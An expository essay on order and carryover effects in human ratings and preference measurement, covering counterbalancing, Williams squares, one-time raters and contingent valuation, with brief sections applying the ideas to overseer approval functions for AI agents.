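# Counterbalancing, Randomized Order and One-Time Raters in Measuring Human Preferences

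## How earlier questions change later judgments, and the designs used against it

An order effect is a difference in a person's judgment of an item caused by its place in a sequence. Examiners show it when they mark a stack of scripts, and survey respondents show it when one question affects their answer to the next. It matters when researchers study preferences by asking people about many things in a row. To counter it, they vary the order of the items, give different items to different people, or use each person for one judgment only. It is less clear whether the resulting number measures a judgment free of the influence of history or only an average over the histories that the raters happened to have.

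Take a physician who has to grade a trainee doctor of middling skill. If she has just watched three poor trainees, she will probably give a higher mark than if she has just watched three good ones. UBC's *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012) describes an experiment on this by researchers at the University of British Columbia and the University of Manchester. Forty-one physicians in England and Wales scored videos of first-year doctors with patients. The doctors followed scripts, so the experimenters knew which performances were good, poor or borderline. About half the physicians began with three good performances and the rest with three poor ones; then all of them scored the same three borderline videos on a six-point scale. The borderline videos averaged 2.7 after good performances and 3.4 after poor ones. Physicians gave them a failing score 55% of the time in the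 first group and 24% of the time in the second. (UBC puts the gap in grades at 30 to 100 percent, depending on the patient case. The averages suggest something nearer a quarter.)

Each physician scored the borderline videos after seeing only one of the two sets of earlier trainees, so the result is a difference between two groups. Because physicians were assigned to the groups at random, the natural interpretation is that the same physician would have given a different score if she had seen other trainees first.

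In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) showed 61 clinicians identical videos in varied orders and found that a single earlier performance was enough to shift scores. A good performance scored 4.36 on average when seen first and 5.01 after a poor one. A borderline performance scored 3.55 when seen first and 2.96 after a good one. The clinicians' written comments also became more positive or more negative, though they covered much the same things. The effect therefore probably doesn't come only from difficulty in turning an impression into a number.

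### Judgment as a function of two things

We can model a person's judgment as a function *f*(item, history), where history is everything the person has seen, heard or judged beforehand. In the physicians' experiment, the item stayed the same but the history changed, and the judgment changed with it.

The phrase "what this physician thinks of this performance" then refers to a single number in only two cases. Either *f* does not depend on the history, so that *f*(*x*, *h*) = *f*(*x*, *h*′) for every item *x* and every pair of histories *h* and *h*′, or someone fixes a particular history *h*₀ and means *f*(*x*, *h*₀). Otherwise, the phrase could refer to any of several numbers, one for each history. One can average these numbers, but only by choosing weights, which means fixing a distribution of histories instead of a single history.

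Economists have a formal version of the first condition. In *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, List (2025) writes a person's outcome in period *t* as *Y*ₜ(*D*ₜ, *D*₋ₜ, *t*), a function of the treatment in that period, the treatments in all other periods, and the period itself. "Temporal stability" is the assumption that the period itself does not affect the outcome, and "causal transience" is the assumption that treatments in other periods do not affect it. If both hold, the outcome depends only on the current treatment, which for a rater means that *f* does not depend on history.

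List considers causal transience the harder of these to satisfy, and illustrates this with an experiment by Gneezy on lying. Participants judged a car seller whose lie about the car's condition cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Among those who saw only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair. Knowing about the $1,000 lie as well halved that share to 18%.

Analysts of ratings often assume that *f* does not depend on history. Test researchers use many-facet Rasch models to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work, and these models usually assume that the order in which a rater scores candidates does not affect her severity or consistency. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) states that this "may be a strong assumption" when raters score one candidate after another, and instead models each rater's scores as an ordered sequence.

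### Two senses of "order"

Researchers use "order" for two different things, and a remedy for one does nothing for the other.

When a rater chooses between two answers, *a* and *b*, which one appears on the left or comes first can sway her choice. In experiments with printed word pairs, people tended to choose the word they read first when both named attractive things (apple, pear) and the word they read second when both named unattractive ones (headache, stomach ache), at least when the wording of the question set up a direction of comparison. In the notation, the item is the ordered pair, so a swap changes *f*((*a*, *b*), *h*) to *f*((*b*, *a*), *h*) and leaves the history *h* unchanged.

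The order of items across a session falls under *h*. A rater may already have compared twenty other pairs, and those comparisons may have taught her what to look for or tired her. Showing every pair in both left-right orders and averaging the two results corrects for left-right position, but it doesn't remove the effects of those earlier comparisons.

### Kinds of order effect

Several distinct processes can make a later judgment differ from an earlier one:

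- Practice: the rater gets better at the task, or surer of how to use the scale, as she goes along.
- Fatigue: the rater grows tired or bored and judges later items with less care.
- Contrast: the judgment moves away from the level of earlier items, so that a middling essay looks better after bad ones.
- Assimilation: the judgment moves towards the level of earlier items, so that a middling essay does better after good ones.
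- Anchoring: an early value or example becomes the starting point for later judgments, which stay too close to it.
- The wish to be consistent: the rater remembers an earlier answer and picks a later one to match it.

Practice and fatigue depend mainly on how many items came earlier, while the other processes depend on which items they were. The part of an order effect that depends on which items came earlier is called carryover. Textbooks define the term differently. *Experimental Design*, a chapter of an open psychology textbook, also counts practice and fatigue as carryover. Goodwin, in *Control Problems in Experimental Research*, separates "progressive" effects from carryover and says that counterbalancing normally works better against progressive effects. The narrower definition is more helpful here because a design can equalize the number of earlier items much more easily than their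 influence.

Studies of essay marking have found both contrast and assimilation, which shift scores in opposite directions. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment that found contrast, in which college students gave the same mediocre essays significantly higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. The paper's own analysis found assimilation in 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese university entrance examination. The more high marks a rater had given among her last nine, the higher her next mark tended to be. The organizers had distributed the essays at random, so good essays clustered only by chance. The effect was weaker among more experienced raters.

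The reason the direction flips is not settled. Zhao and colleagues note that most of the contrast results come from experiments with untrained raters and few essays, while professional marking may become semi-automatic, which would favour assimilation. Training can't fully explain the difference, since the physicians knew the assessment form well and still showed contrast (though they too scored only six videos each). A designer who does not know the direction in advance cannot correct for earlier judgments by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

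Researchers also can't rely on raters to correct for the effect themselves. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a collection of texts scored for subjectivity, noticed feeling more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and tending to score the next texts lower. Clinical examiners seem to be less aware of the effect. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review, reports contrast effects across many kinds of examination and says that examiners lack insight into their own susceptibility.

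The wish to be consistent is easiest to see when one rater makes several judgments about the same person. In *Evaluating students*, Bertram (2012) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who in his early years of grading read all the essays in one student's booklet in succession. He eventually noticed that his marks within each booklet were strikingly similar. Good students may write uniformly good essays, or the mark for the first essay may have shaped his reading of the second. A concern for fairness can have a similar result. *Experimental Design* gives the example of participants who judge an attractive and an unattractive defendant alike because they want to treat the two equally.

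Earlier questions can affect later judgments, just as earlier items can. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026) summarizes survey findings that when people answer specific questions first, their overall evaluation correlates more strongly with those answers. A series of items can also lead participants to guess the purpose of the study. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, describes workers whose room lighting changes at intervals. They may notice the changes, form a theory about the study's purpose, and respond to the theory as well as to the light. He calls this sensitization, and it would be less likely, if it happened at all, in someone who worked under one level of light throughout.

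### The designs

Most of the remedies use either a within-subject design, in which each person judges several conditions or items, or a between-subjects design, in which different people judge different conditions.

With a fixed order, every rater has judged the same earlier items before reaching a given one. This makes raters comparable with one another, but researchers can't separate the effect of an item from the effect of its position. If an attractive defendant always comes first, a harsher verdict on the unattractive one might be due to the defendant's looks or to the rater's boredom.

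Randomizing the order separately for each rater prevents any item from getting a systematic advantage from its position. But raters then judge the same item after seeing different earlier items, so some of their apparent disagreement may come from the order in which they saw the items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* offers this as a partial explanation of why its annotators' scores differed.

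Counterbalancing leaves less to chance than random ordering because the researcher assigns orders so that each item appears equally often in each position and, in some designs, equally often after each of the other items. Using every possible order takes 6 sequences for three items and 120 for five, so researchers often use a balanced subset, such as a Latin square.

In a between-subjects design, each rater sees only one condition, so the other conditions cannot affect her judgments. She may still judge many items within that condition, and the earlier items can affect how she judges later ones.

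A one-time rater, or fresh rater, gives a first judgment, meaning one that follows no earlier item in the study, and then leaves the study for good. Using one-time raters is stricter than between-subjects assignment, though the two are easily confused. The physicians in the grading experiment were assigned to start with either good or poor performances, but each had already given three scores before the first borderline video.

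Finally, the researcher can put a pause or an unrelated task between items and hope that the influence of the earlier ones fades. Zhao and colleagues cite work on a large standardized test in which longer intervals between ratings were associated with weaker assimilation. Greenwald notes that a pause helps only to the extent that the earlier effect is not permanent. Very long pauses create a different problem. List discusses a study that twice measured what people would pay to offset carbon emissions, 10 to 11 months apart. Few would worry about carryover after such a gap, but people's views of climate change may have shifted in the meantime, and some participants may have dropped out.

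### Approval functions

An approval function maps each item or action to the rating a person would give it. In the training method described in *MONA* (2025), an AI agent's reward includes an overseer's estimate of how far an action improves the prospects for later steps, so the agent gains nothing from a strategy whose point the overseer cannot see. Under other proposals, the system would take whichever action its overseer would rate highest. Approval functions are hard to write down, and a follow-up study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), calls defining one for complex driving scenarios "a hard oversight problem".

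A human overseer's rating depends on what she has already seen as well as on the action she is rating, so it is a function *f*(action, history). Suppose an overseer would give plan A a 6 and plan B a 5 if each were the first plan she saw. Instead, she sees A just after a brilliant plan and gives it a 4, while she sees B first and gives it a 5. An agent that relies on the recorded ratings chooses B, even though the overseer would have rated A higher if she had seen each plan first. The developer can fix this by collecting both ratings under the same history.

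The problem is worse if the brilliant plan taught the overseer to notice a shortcut that A takes and B does not, so that from then on she ranks B above A whenever she compares them. Each history then yields a consistent ranking, but the rankings conflict, and more careful measurement can't determine which of them is "her" approval. Somebody has to choose a reference history, meaning the history or distribution of histories under which her judgment counts as the standard.

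More idealized schemes have the same gap. *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a person who answers questions with the help of a machine that imitates how she would answer with the same help, and so on without end. It calls this "our best precisely specified model" of a human's enlightened judgment, though it also describes the model as pretty problematic. Such a machine takes in a question and returns the person's answer, so its specification would also have to state what she had been looking at just before the question.

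Researchers have dealt with the influence of earlier questions in four ways. Many experimenters treat it as a disturbance and balance or randomize the order of items to spread it evenly, so that it doesn't distort comparisons between averages. Others trust only first judgments and would ask each rater once. Advocates of joint evaluation would show the items side by side, because people often judge badly when they have nothing to compare an item with. And some hold that people's opinions always depend on what they were asked before, so the researcher has to choose the earlier questions and report them.

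## The case for balancing the order and averaging

A late place in the session, or a bad item just before, can change how a person rates an item. Experimenters who balance or randomize the order treat these effects the way a farmer comparing varieties of wheat treats uneven soil. They aim to correct the difference between the items' averages, not each individual judgment.

### From lifted weights to Latin squares

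In 1855 the German physicist Gustav Fechner began a long series of experiments on his own sense of weight. He lifted two vessels one after the other, one containing a small extra weight, and judged which was heavier. His answers also depended on which vessel he lifted first and which stood on the left, so he used four arrangements equally often, with the heavier vessel on the left or right and lifted first or second.

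Fechner converted the share of correct answers in each arrangement into a score, using a scale on which separate influences should add up. Let *D* be the effect of the extra weight, *p* the effect of lifting the heavier vessel first, and *q* the effect of having it on the left. If *p* changes sign when the lifting order is reversed, and *q* when the vessels swap sides, then the four scores, leaving out a constant for his sensitivity, are *D* + *p* + *q*, *D* − *p* + *q*, *D* + *p* − *q* and *D* − *p* − *q*, and their average is *D*.

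He also realized that this works only if one averages the scores, not the percentages. Suppose *D* and *p* are both 0.5 and *q* is zero. The score is then 1 when he lifts the heavier vessel first and 0 when he lifts it second, or 92% and 50% correct answers. The average score is 0.5, which equals *D*. But the average percentage is 71%, which converts back to a score of only 0.39. So an influence that cancels on one scale may not cancel on another, and a rater's marks out of six may not be on a scale where it cancels.

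Fechner balanced the order within each pair. Peirce and Jastrow, in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), also balanced the order across a session and introduced randomization. One of them felt the pressure on a fingertip go up and then down, or down and then up, and said which change came first. On a typical day they did 25 trials with each of three sizes of change, from largest to smallest, then went through the sizes again in reverse.

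Within each set of 25 trials, the operator used a shuffled pack of red and black cards to choose which change to make first, to keep the subject from guessing. Peirce and Jastrow admitted that chance would sometimes produce long runs of one kind, which might confuse the subject, but they thought it would be worse for the subject to know that long runs never happened. Balancing a sequence more exactly also makes it easier to predict. Each pack held 12 cards of one colour and 13 of the other, and Jastrow unconsciously fell into the habit of keeping count and answering accordingly.

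Balanced arrangements became a general method in agriculture. A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column. In *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, Richardson credits Ronald Fisher with proposing such squares for experiments in 1925. In a field, the rows and columns are strips of land, so every variety of wheat gets its share of any wet or stony ground. In a rating study, each row can be one rater's session and each column a position in that session.

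Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, tried to separate two aims that he thought experimenters had confused: making a comparison more precise and getting a valid estimate of its error. Balancing helps with precision, but a valid estimate of error also requires randomization. Experimenters estimate the error from the variation left over in their data, which is a fair guide only if each item was equally likely to get any of the places open to it.

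A rater judges several items in succession, and the earlier ones may still influence her. In *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, Williams (1949) constructed sequences for any experiment that applies several treatments in turn to the same material. An experimenter can use these sequences to estimate "residual effects", a form of carryover, and then adjust the results for them.

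### How ABBA cancels a steady drift

The simplest balanced order is ABBA, in which a rater judges A, then B twice, then A again. Suppose that her scores drift upwards by a constant amount *d* from each trial to the next, perhaps because she is becoming more lenient. Without any drift she would give *a* to A and *b* to B. Her four scores are then:

- Trial 1: *a* + *d*
- Trial 2: *b* + 2*d*
- Trial 3: *b* + 3*d*
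- Trial 4: *a* + 4*d*

A's average is *a* + 5*d*/2 and B's is *b* + 5*d*/2, so the difference between them is *a* − *b*, whatever the value of *d*. The same argument works for longer lists. If a rater judges *n* items and then repeats them in reverse order, the item in position *k* comes up again in position 2*n* + 1 − *k*, so every item has the same average position. In Peirce and Jastrow's sessions, each of the three sizes had an average position of 3.5 out of 6.

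The proof depends on the drift being linear. If the rater is instead one point too generous on the first trial and steady from then on, A's average goes up by half a point and B's doesn't change. Giving half the raters the order BAAB corrects this, because both items then appear equally often in every position.

Goodwin points out that participants may be able to predict what comes next in a reversed order. He describes an alternative, block randomization, in which every condition appears once in random order before any of them appears again. (A participant who keeps count, as Jastrow did, can still predict the last item in each block.)

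ABBA also does little about carryover. The first A follows nothing, the first B follows A, and the second B and second A both follow B. If A lowers whatever judgment follows it, one B judgment will be too low, but neither A judgment will be affected.

### The Williams square

With four items and four raters, a Williams square gives each item the same positions and nearly the same predecessors:

| Rater | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
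|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each column contains A, B, C and D once, so each item fills each position once. The neighbouring pairs are AB, BD and DC in the first row, BC, CA and AD in the second, CD, DB and BA in the third, and DA, AC and CB in the fourth. These are all 12 ordered pairs of different letters, so each item directly follows each of the others exactly once.

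An ordinary Latin square doesn't guarantee this. The square with rows ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC also puts every item in every position, but B comes straight after A in three of the four rows and never straight after C or D. If A makes the next item look bad, it lowers only B's ratings.

The first row of the balanced square zigzags through the four letters in the order A, B, D, C. Each new row moves every letter one place forward in the alphabet, with D going back to A. This balances the order because the steps in the first row are all different. A to B is one place forward, B to D is two, and D to C is three, counting from D round to A. Each row keeps those steps but starts from a different letter, so across the four rows each letter is followed exactly once by each of the others.

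With an odd number of items, the zigzag repeats some steps and misses others. For five items, the first row is ABECD, with steps of one, three, three and one. A second square made of the reversed rows adds the missing steps of two and four. Williams's design therefore needs *n* sequences when the number of items *n* is even and 2*n* when it is odd.

### What cancels when effects add up

We can use a simple model to work out exactly what the square achieves. Suppose that each score is a sum of four parts, plus random noise:

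score = *r*(rater) + *a*(item) + *p*(position) + *c*(previous item)

Here *r* is the rater's general leniency, *a* is the effect of the item itself, *p* is the effect of its position, and *c* is the carryover from the item just before it. The first item in a session has no predecessor, so its *c* is zero.

Each rater scores every item once, so every item's average includes the same average leniency *R*. Each item fills every position once, so every average also includes the same position effect *P*. Ignoring noise, the averages for A and B are:

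mean(A) = *R* + *P* + *a*(A) + [*c*(B) + *c*(C) + *c*(D)]/4

mean(B) = *R* + *P* + *a*(B) + [*c*(A) + *c*(C) + *c*(D)]/4

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

mean(A) − mean(B) = *a*(A) − *a*(B) + [*c*(B) − *c*(A)]/4

Leniency and position cancel, whatever the shape of the position effect. The carryover from C and D also cancels, because it affects A and B equally. But part of the carryover from A and B remains, because no item follows itself. Suppose A is a brilliant plan that lowers the next score by 0.8, while B has no effect on what follows. B loses points whenever it follows A, and A has no matching loss, so the comparison overstates A's advantage by 0.2. With *n* items, this error is the difference between the two items' carryover divided by *n*, so with 20 items it would be 0.04.

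An experimenter can remove this remainder by estimating the carryover and subtracting it, which is what Williams designed the squares for. Another way is to repeat the last item of each row, which gives ABDCC, BCADD, CDBAA and DACBB. Each item then follows every item once, including itself, and appears once in each of the five positions, so the carryover cancels in the raw averages. *Change-over designs* (1970), a text from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, describes this method and notes that it makes the effects of the items and the carryover orthogonal, so an analyst can estimate each without interference from the other. The method suits cows on different feeds better than raters, because a person who scores the same essay twice in a row will probably repeat her first score.

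The basic square also balances only the effect of the item immediately before. In the four-item square, A comes two places after B and two places after D, but never two places after C. Williams found larger designs that balance the effects of all preceding items, provided those effects simply add up. They take *n*(*n* − 1) sequences when *n* is a prime or a power of a prime, which is 12 for four items. *Experimental Designs Balanced for Pairs of Residual Effect* (Williams, 1950) later gave designs with the same number of sequences in which each item comes after every pair of other items.

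### What doesn't cancel

The model assumes that the previous item shifts the score of every later item by the same amount, which is often false. For example, a plan that exposes a hidden shortcut will lower the score of a later plan that uses the shortcut but won't affect the others. To allow for this, we have to add a fifth part to the score, *g*(item, previous item), which depends on the particular combination and which statisticians call an interaction.

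A's average now includes [*g*(A, B) + *g*(A, C) + *g*(A, D)]/4, and B's includes [*g*(B, A) + *g*(B, C) + *g*(B, D)]/4. Leniency and position still cancel, but these two sums may differ. Balancing ensures that A and B each follow the other items equally often, but it can't ensure that the preceding items affect the ratings of A and B in the same way.

Suppose that raters give B a 5.7 in every history and give A a 6 unless they have just seen C, which makes them notice A's shortcut and give A a 4. In the square, only the second rater sees A straight after C. A's average is (6 + 6 + 6 + 4)/4 = 5.5, so B wins even though three of the four raters scored A higher. If raters remember the shortcut for the rest of the session, the third rater also gives A a 4, and A's average falls to 5. If the experimenter replaces C with a plan that doesn't make raters notice the shortcut, A wins. Reporting only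 that B beat A leaves out that the result depends on C being in the study.

With only two conditions, A and B, the same kind of interaction biases the comparison when the carryover from A to B differs from the carryover from B to A.

Defenders of balancing can reply that the additivity assumption can be checked. Fechner checked it for his weights and reported that the effects of lifting order and side didn't depend much on the size of the extra weight, although they did change when his arms were tired or the vessels were heavier. But what held for one man lifting weights may not hold for people judging essays or plans, where an earlier item can teach the rater something about a later one.

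### Randomizing when there are too many orders

Goodwin describes a study by Reynolds in which 15 chess players looked at six unfinished games and estimated how good the people playing them were. Six games have 720 possible orders, too many for 15 participants to cover, so Reynolds drew a random order for each participant. With three more participants, he could also have used a six-row Williams square, which requires the number of participants to be a multiple of six.

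Twenty items can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion orders, but a Williams square needs only 20 of them to balance positions and immediate predecessors. Nobody can exactly balance the whole sequence of earlier items, but randomization balances it on average. Swapping items A and B in any given order produces another order that is equally likely, so A and B have the same chance of coming late, just after C, or after a long run of poor items. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know in advance which of these matters.

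This guarantee is only about chances, so a small study can still end up unbalanced. *Row-Column Designs*, a chapter on experimental layouts, contains a plan for eight judges who each taste four items. Item 4 comes first for four of the judges and item 3 comes first for none. If eight judges each get a random order of four items, the chance that at least one item never comes first is about 38%. With 40 judges, it is about 1 in 25,000. An experimenter with few raters can do better by using a balanced square and randomly assigning items to its letters and raters to its rows.

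Randomizing the order doesn't remove interactions either. In the example with the shortcut, A comes straight after C in a quarter of all orders, so A would still lose half a point on average, even with a million raters.

### Averages over histories as a target

One objection to averaging is that the final number may not match anyone's judgment. Nobody in the example gave A a 5.5. Defenders can answer that the same is true of most averages. A wheat variety's average yield over many plots may not match the yield of any one plot, but it is still useful for choosing what to sow. The experimenter does need to say which conditions the average covers.

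*The Gain in Efficiency Resulting from the Use of Balanced Designs* (Yates, 1938), for example, analyses a nutrition experiment in which twenty-four schoolchildren each received three of four treatments, one in each term of the school year. The aim was to compare the treatments' average effects over the three terms, and this design did so more precisely than the alternatives Yates considered. He stated that the design deliberately eliminated cumulative effects, and that his estimates assumed no residual effect lasting beyond the holidays. Measuring the effect of a full year on one treatment would require keeping each child on the same treatment. The two designs have different estimands, meaning that they estimate different but equally real quantities.

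Defenders can also argue that every judgment follows earlier experiences, so there is no judgment without a history to compare the average with. Even a rater who scores only one essay has read others before, and may have spent the morning arguing with a colleague. An average over many histories therefore seems at least as reasonable a target as a judgment that follows one particular history.

I think this is a good answer to the objection that the average measures nothing, but it doesn't show whether the histories in the study are the ones people care about.

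They are close for an examination like the Chinese one that Zhao and colleagues studied, where essays reach the raters in random order, because an average over random orders describes the mark an essay can be expected to receive. The average doesn't correct a particular candidate's mark for the effect of the essays the rater happened to read before it.

Outside such settings, people rarely meet things in shuffled order. In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) argued that psychologists should sample experimental situations that represent the ones people actually face. For raters, this would mean drawing their histories from ordinary life instead of from permutations of the study's items. Brunswik conceded that doing this fully would ideally take coordinated projects on a scale experimental psychology had never seen.

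## The case for asking each rater only once

Asking each rater only once is the simplest way to keep earlier items from affecting a judgment, because there are no earlier items. People who favour this design regard a rater's first judgment as uncontaminated, and they trust a later judgment only as far as it matches what the same person would have said if that item had come first.

One-time raters also bring past experience to the study, and people disagree about whether it gives their first judgment a context of its own. But the experimenter didn't create that experience. If chance decides who judges plan A and who judges plan B, then over many raters the two groups have the same mix of past experience. Counterbalancing gives both plans the same positions, but everyone who rates B second has just rated A, and everyone who rates A second has just rated B, so what raters experience just before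 the second rating still differs between the plans.

### When a second judgment can stand in for a first

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, work out when second judgments can estimate the same effect as first ones. In their basic case, half the participants get condition A then B, and the other half get B then A. The first period alone is an ordinary between-subjects experiment, so the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the effect of the condition. In the second period, however, everyone has already been through the other condition.

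To define what the earlier condition did, Ho and Min use a "potential outcome without prior exposure". This is the result a person would have given in the second period if the experimenter had recruited her only then. Write *Y*₂(B) for that rating of B, and *Y*₂(A, B) for the rating she gives B after A. The carryover from A to B is then:

*C*(A→B) = *Y*₂(A, B) − *Y*₂(B)

A counterbalanced design never measures *Y*₂(B), because everyone who rates in the second period has already rated in the first. The nearest substitute is the first-period ratings of B, but they come from other people at an earlier time. Ho and Min prove that the second-period difference still equals the between-subjects effect if three conditions hold. To illustrate these conditions, suppose that people who have rated nothing else give A an average of 6 and B an average of 5.

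Average carryover must be the same in both orders. If rating any plan makes people half a point stricter about the next one, second ratings average 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B, and the difference is still 1. But A might draw attention to a weakness in B, so that B loses 1.5 points after A while A loses only 0.5 after B. The second ratings are then 5.5 and 3.5, and the difference doubles to 2. The error equals the carryover gap, which is the difference in average carryover between the two orders. This error can even reverse a result. Ho and Min imagine a trial of an opioid that relieves pain but causes such severe withdrawal that patients who switch from it to a placebo make the drug look harmful.

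Analysts usually pool the two periods. Ho and Min show that the standard regression then gives a weighted average of the two periods' estimates. With equal weights, the estimated difference between the plans would be 1.5, so pooling only halves the error.

The next condition is ignorability. Once the analyst has adjusted for the raters' measured characteristics, the plan a person judges second must be unrelated to how that person would have rated the plans without prior exposure. Suppose there is no carryover, but A is so long that impatient people quit after reading it. Patient people would give B a 6 and impatient people, who are equally common, would give it a 4. Only patient people remain to rate B second, so B averages 6 instead of 5 and appears equal to A, which also averages 6. Raters may also change without leaving, for instance if A prompts them to read up on the subject before the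 next session.

Finally, the condition of parallel trends allows ratings to drift between periods, but only by the same amount for both plans. A week of bad weather that takes half a point off everything does no harm. If a project resembling A fails in the news that week, though, even people who have never seen either plan may now give A a 5. The second-period comparison is then right for the second week and wrong for the first. (Ho and Min's own example is a problem-solving prompt that changes how participants approach later problems. By their definitions this looks more like carryover, since someone recruited only for the second session would never have seen the prompt.)

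These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because two errors can cancel by chance. But Ho and Min don't recommend counterbalanced designs for estimating an ordinary treatment effect, because they consider the conditions hard to verify. They are more lenient when participants are scarce, as in studies of venture capitalists. One alternative they offer is to randomize the second condition too, so that some people get the same condition twice. This makes ignorability much more credible, but direct carryover remains. A researcher who doubts the conditions can also discard the second period and analyse only the first.

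One of Ho and Min's examples suggests that a single earlier question can affect the results. In a survey experiment, Clifford and colleagues asked whether the United States should spend more or less on foreign aid, and told some respondents that aid makes up less than 1% of the federal budget. In one version, people gave their opinion once. In the other, everyone answered without the information, then answered the same question again after some of them had received it. The estimated effect of the information differed substantially between the versions. Ho and Min think carryover may be the reason, though they consider the mechanism unclear.

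The theorem takes the between-subjects effect as the target and gives the conditions under which another design would also measure it, so it doesn't establish that the first judgment is the right one to aim for. Ho and Min accept that the effect of a sequence can be worth knowing in its own right, for instance to a school deciding whether to teach New Math before or after a standard curriculum.

### One valuation question per respondent

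Economists who put a money value on public goods have a separate reason for asking only once, which applies even to people whose preferences never change. In a contingent valuation survey, respondents learn what a policy would do and what it would cost them, then vote for or against it. Different people see different costs, and the researcher estimates average willingness to pay from how support falls as the cost rises. According to *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025), early surveys asked people to name a value, but yes-or-no questions took over after 1979, and the single yes-or-no question is now the "gold standard".

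The argument for asking each rater only once is about incentives. Carson and Groves (2011) explain in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* that, under certain conditions, a truthful answer to a single question is the respondent's best strategy, whatever other people do. She has to believe that the survey might influence the decision and that she would have to pay if the policy went ahead. Her vote can then only make this policy more or less likely at this price, so she has nothing to gain by misreporting.

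A second question can give people a reason to answer untruthfully. Suppose a homeowner values burying the overhead wires in her suburb at $5,000. She says yes at $2,000, and the survey then offers much the same thing for $4,000. Her honest answer is still yes, but saying no might improve her chance of getting the cheaper version.

McNair, Bennett and Hensher (2010), in *A comparison of responses to single and repeated discrete choice questions*, tested this by asking homeowners in the Australian Capital Territory about a public good, the burial of overhead wires. One group answered a single question and another answered four. Average willingness to pay was A$6,908 in the single-question group and A$5,369 in the four-question group, a difference that was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. Within the four-question group, the estimate fell from A$6,586 at the first question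 to A$4,929 at the second and stayed low after that.

Someone who trusts only first judgments would predict the drop after the first answer. Knowing that more questions were coming seems to have made little difference to that first answer, which suggests that researchers could take first judgments from longer surveys. But both estimates had 95% intervals more than $3,000 wide, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

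McNair and colleagues also found that later answers depended on the costs people had already seen. Estimated willingness to pay was $8,116 when the current cost was the lowest so far and $4,140 when it was the highest. Respondents may have been answering strategically. They may instead have treated the earlier costs as a clue to what the work was worth, or compared later offers with one they had already accepted. In these last two cases, the earlier questions changed the preference itself, and better incentives wouldn't remove the effect.

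The incentive argument also has exceptions. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) derive conditions under which people also have reason to answer a sequence of yes-or-no questions truthfully. One method is to pick one question at random from each person's sequence and count only that answer. McNair and colleagues accept that this works in the laboratory but doubt that survey respondents would believe an agency had paid for four answers and would ignore three.

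Carson and Groves don't think the single question is always the best choice, because each answer shows only whether a person values the policy at more or less than one price. In the Australian survey, 1,163 people in the single-question group supplied 1,090 usable answers, while 292 people in the other group supplied 1,112. Whitehead and colleagues examined 120 data sets and found that in 22% of comparisons between two costs, support was higher at the higher cost. Different people saw the two costs, so small samples may have differed by chance without anyone being irrational.

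### What one answer per person leaves unknown

Larger samples would smooth out such reversals, but each person can give a first judgment of only one item. With enough one-time raters, a researcher can learn the average first judgment of every item and how those judgments spread around the average, but she can't observe how the same person's first judgments of A and B are related, however large the sample.

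The table describes two hypothetical populations, each with three groups of equal size. It shows how members of each group would rate plan A or plan B if they saw only that plan.

| Group | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First third | A 6, B 1 | A 6, B 4 |
| Second third | A 3, B 4 | A 3, B 4 |
| Last third | A 3, B 4 | A 3, B 1 |

In both populations, a third of people would give A a 6 and the rest would give it a 3. A third would give B a 1 and the rest would give it a 4. So A averages 4 and B averages 3 in both. Yet only one third of the first population would rate A higher than B, compared with two thirds of the second. If each person rated only A or only B, a researcher couldn't tell the populations apart even with a million raters. The researcher could conclude only that between one third and two thirds of people would rate A higher.

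A researcher could ask each person to compare plans A and B directly. The first judgments would then show what share of people choose A over B, though people may not choose between two plans the same way they rate each one alone. With three plans, one comparison per rater can't show whether each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose two thirds of raters choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A, with each rater making only one comparison. A third of the population may rank the plans A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, in which case everyone has a consistent ranking. But the results would be the same if two thirds of people each preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the other third had the reverse preferences, in which case no one has a consistent ranking.

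The limit is especially awkward for an approval function that consists of one overseer's first judgments, because she can supply only one of its values. The rest are ratings she would have given in situations that never arose.

Often an average is enough. A government deciding whether to bury wires may need to know only how much residents value it on average, and it can draw a new sample from the same population for each option it considers. This gives an average of first judgments for any number of options, as long as the population doesn't change between samples.

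Researchers who want to know more about individuals can match raters on characteristics such as age or occupation. If these predicted which of the three groups a person belonged to, the researcher could show A to half of each group and B to the other half, and could then tell the two populations in the table apart. Matching works only as well as those characteristics predict ratings. People of the same age and occupation still disagree, so the original problem remains within each matched set. Asking people about their tastes beforehand would give better matches, but answering those questions would give raters some of the history that the design is meant to avoid.

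### Resetting the judge

Matching replaces a person with someone similar. A more radical idea is to keep the same rater but return her, before each item, to the state she was in before the study. Every judgment would then be her first, and the researcher could read her ranking from those judgments.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described HCH, a model of enlightened judgment in which a person consults a machine that imitates her. He wasn't trying to remove order effects, but each question in effect goes to a new copy of her who has met none of the other questions. Nobody can do this with real people. One copy's work on a question can't influence another copy's answer to an unrelated one. Order can still matter within a copy's own work, because she reads the answers to her sub-questions in some sequence.

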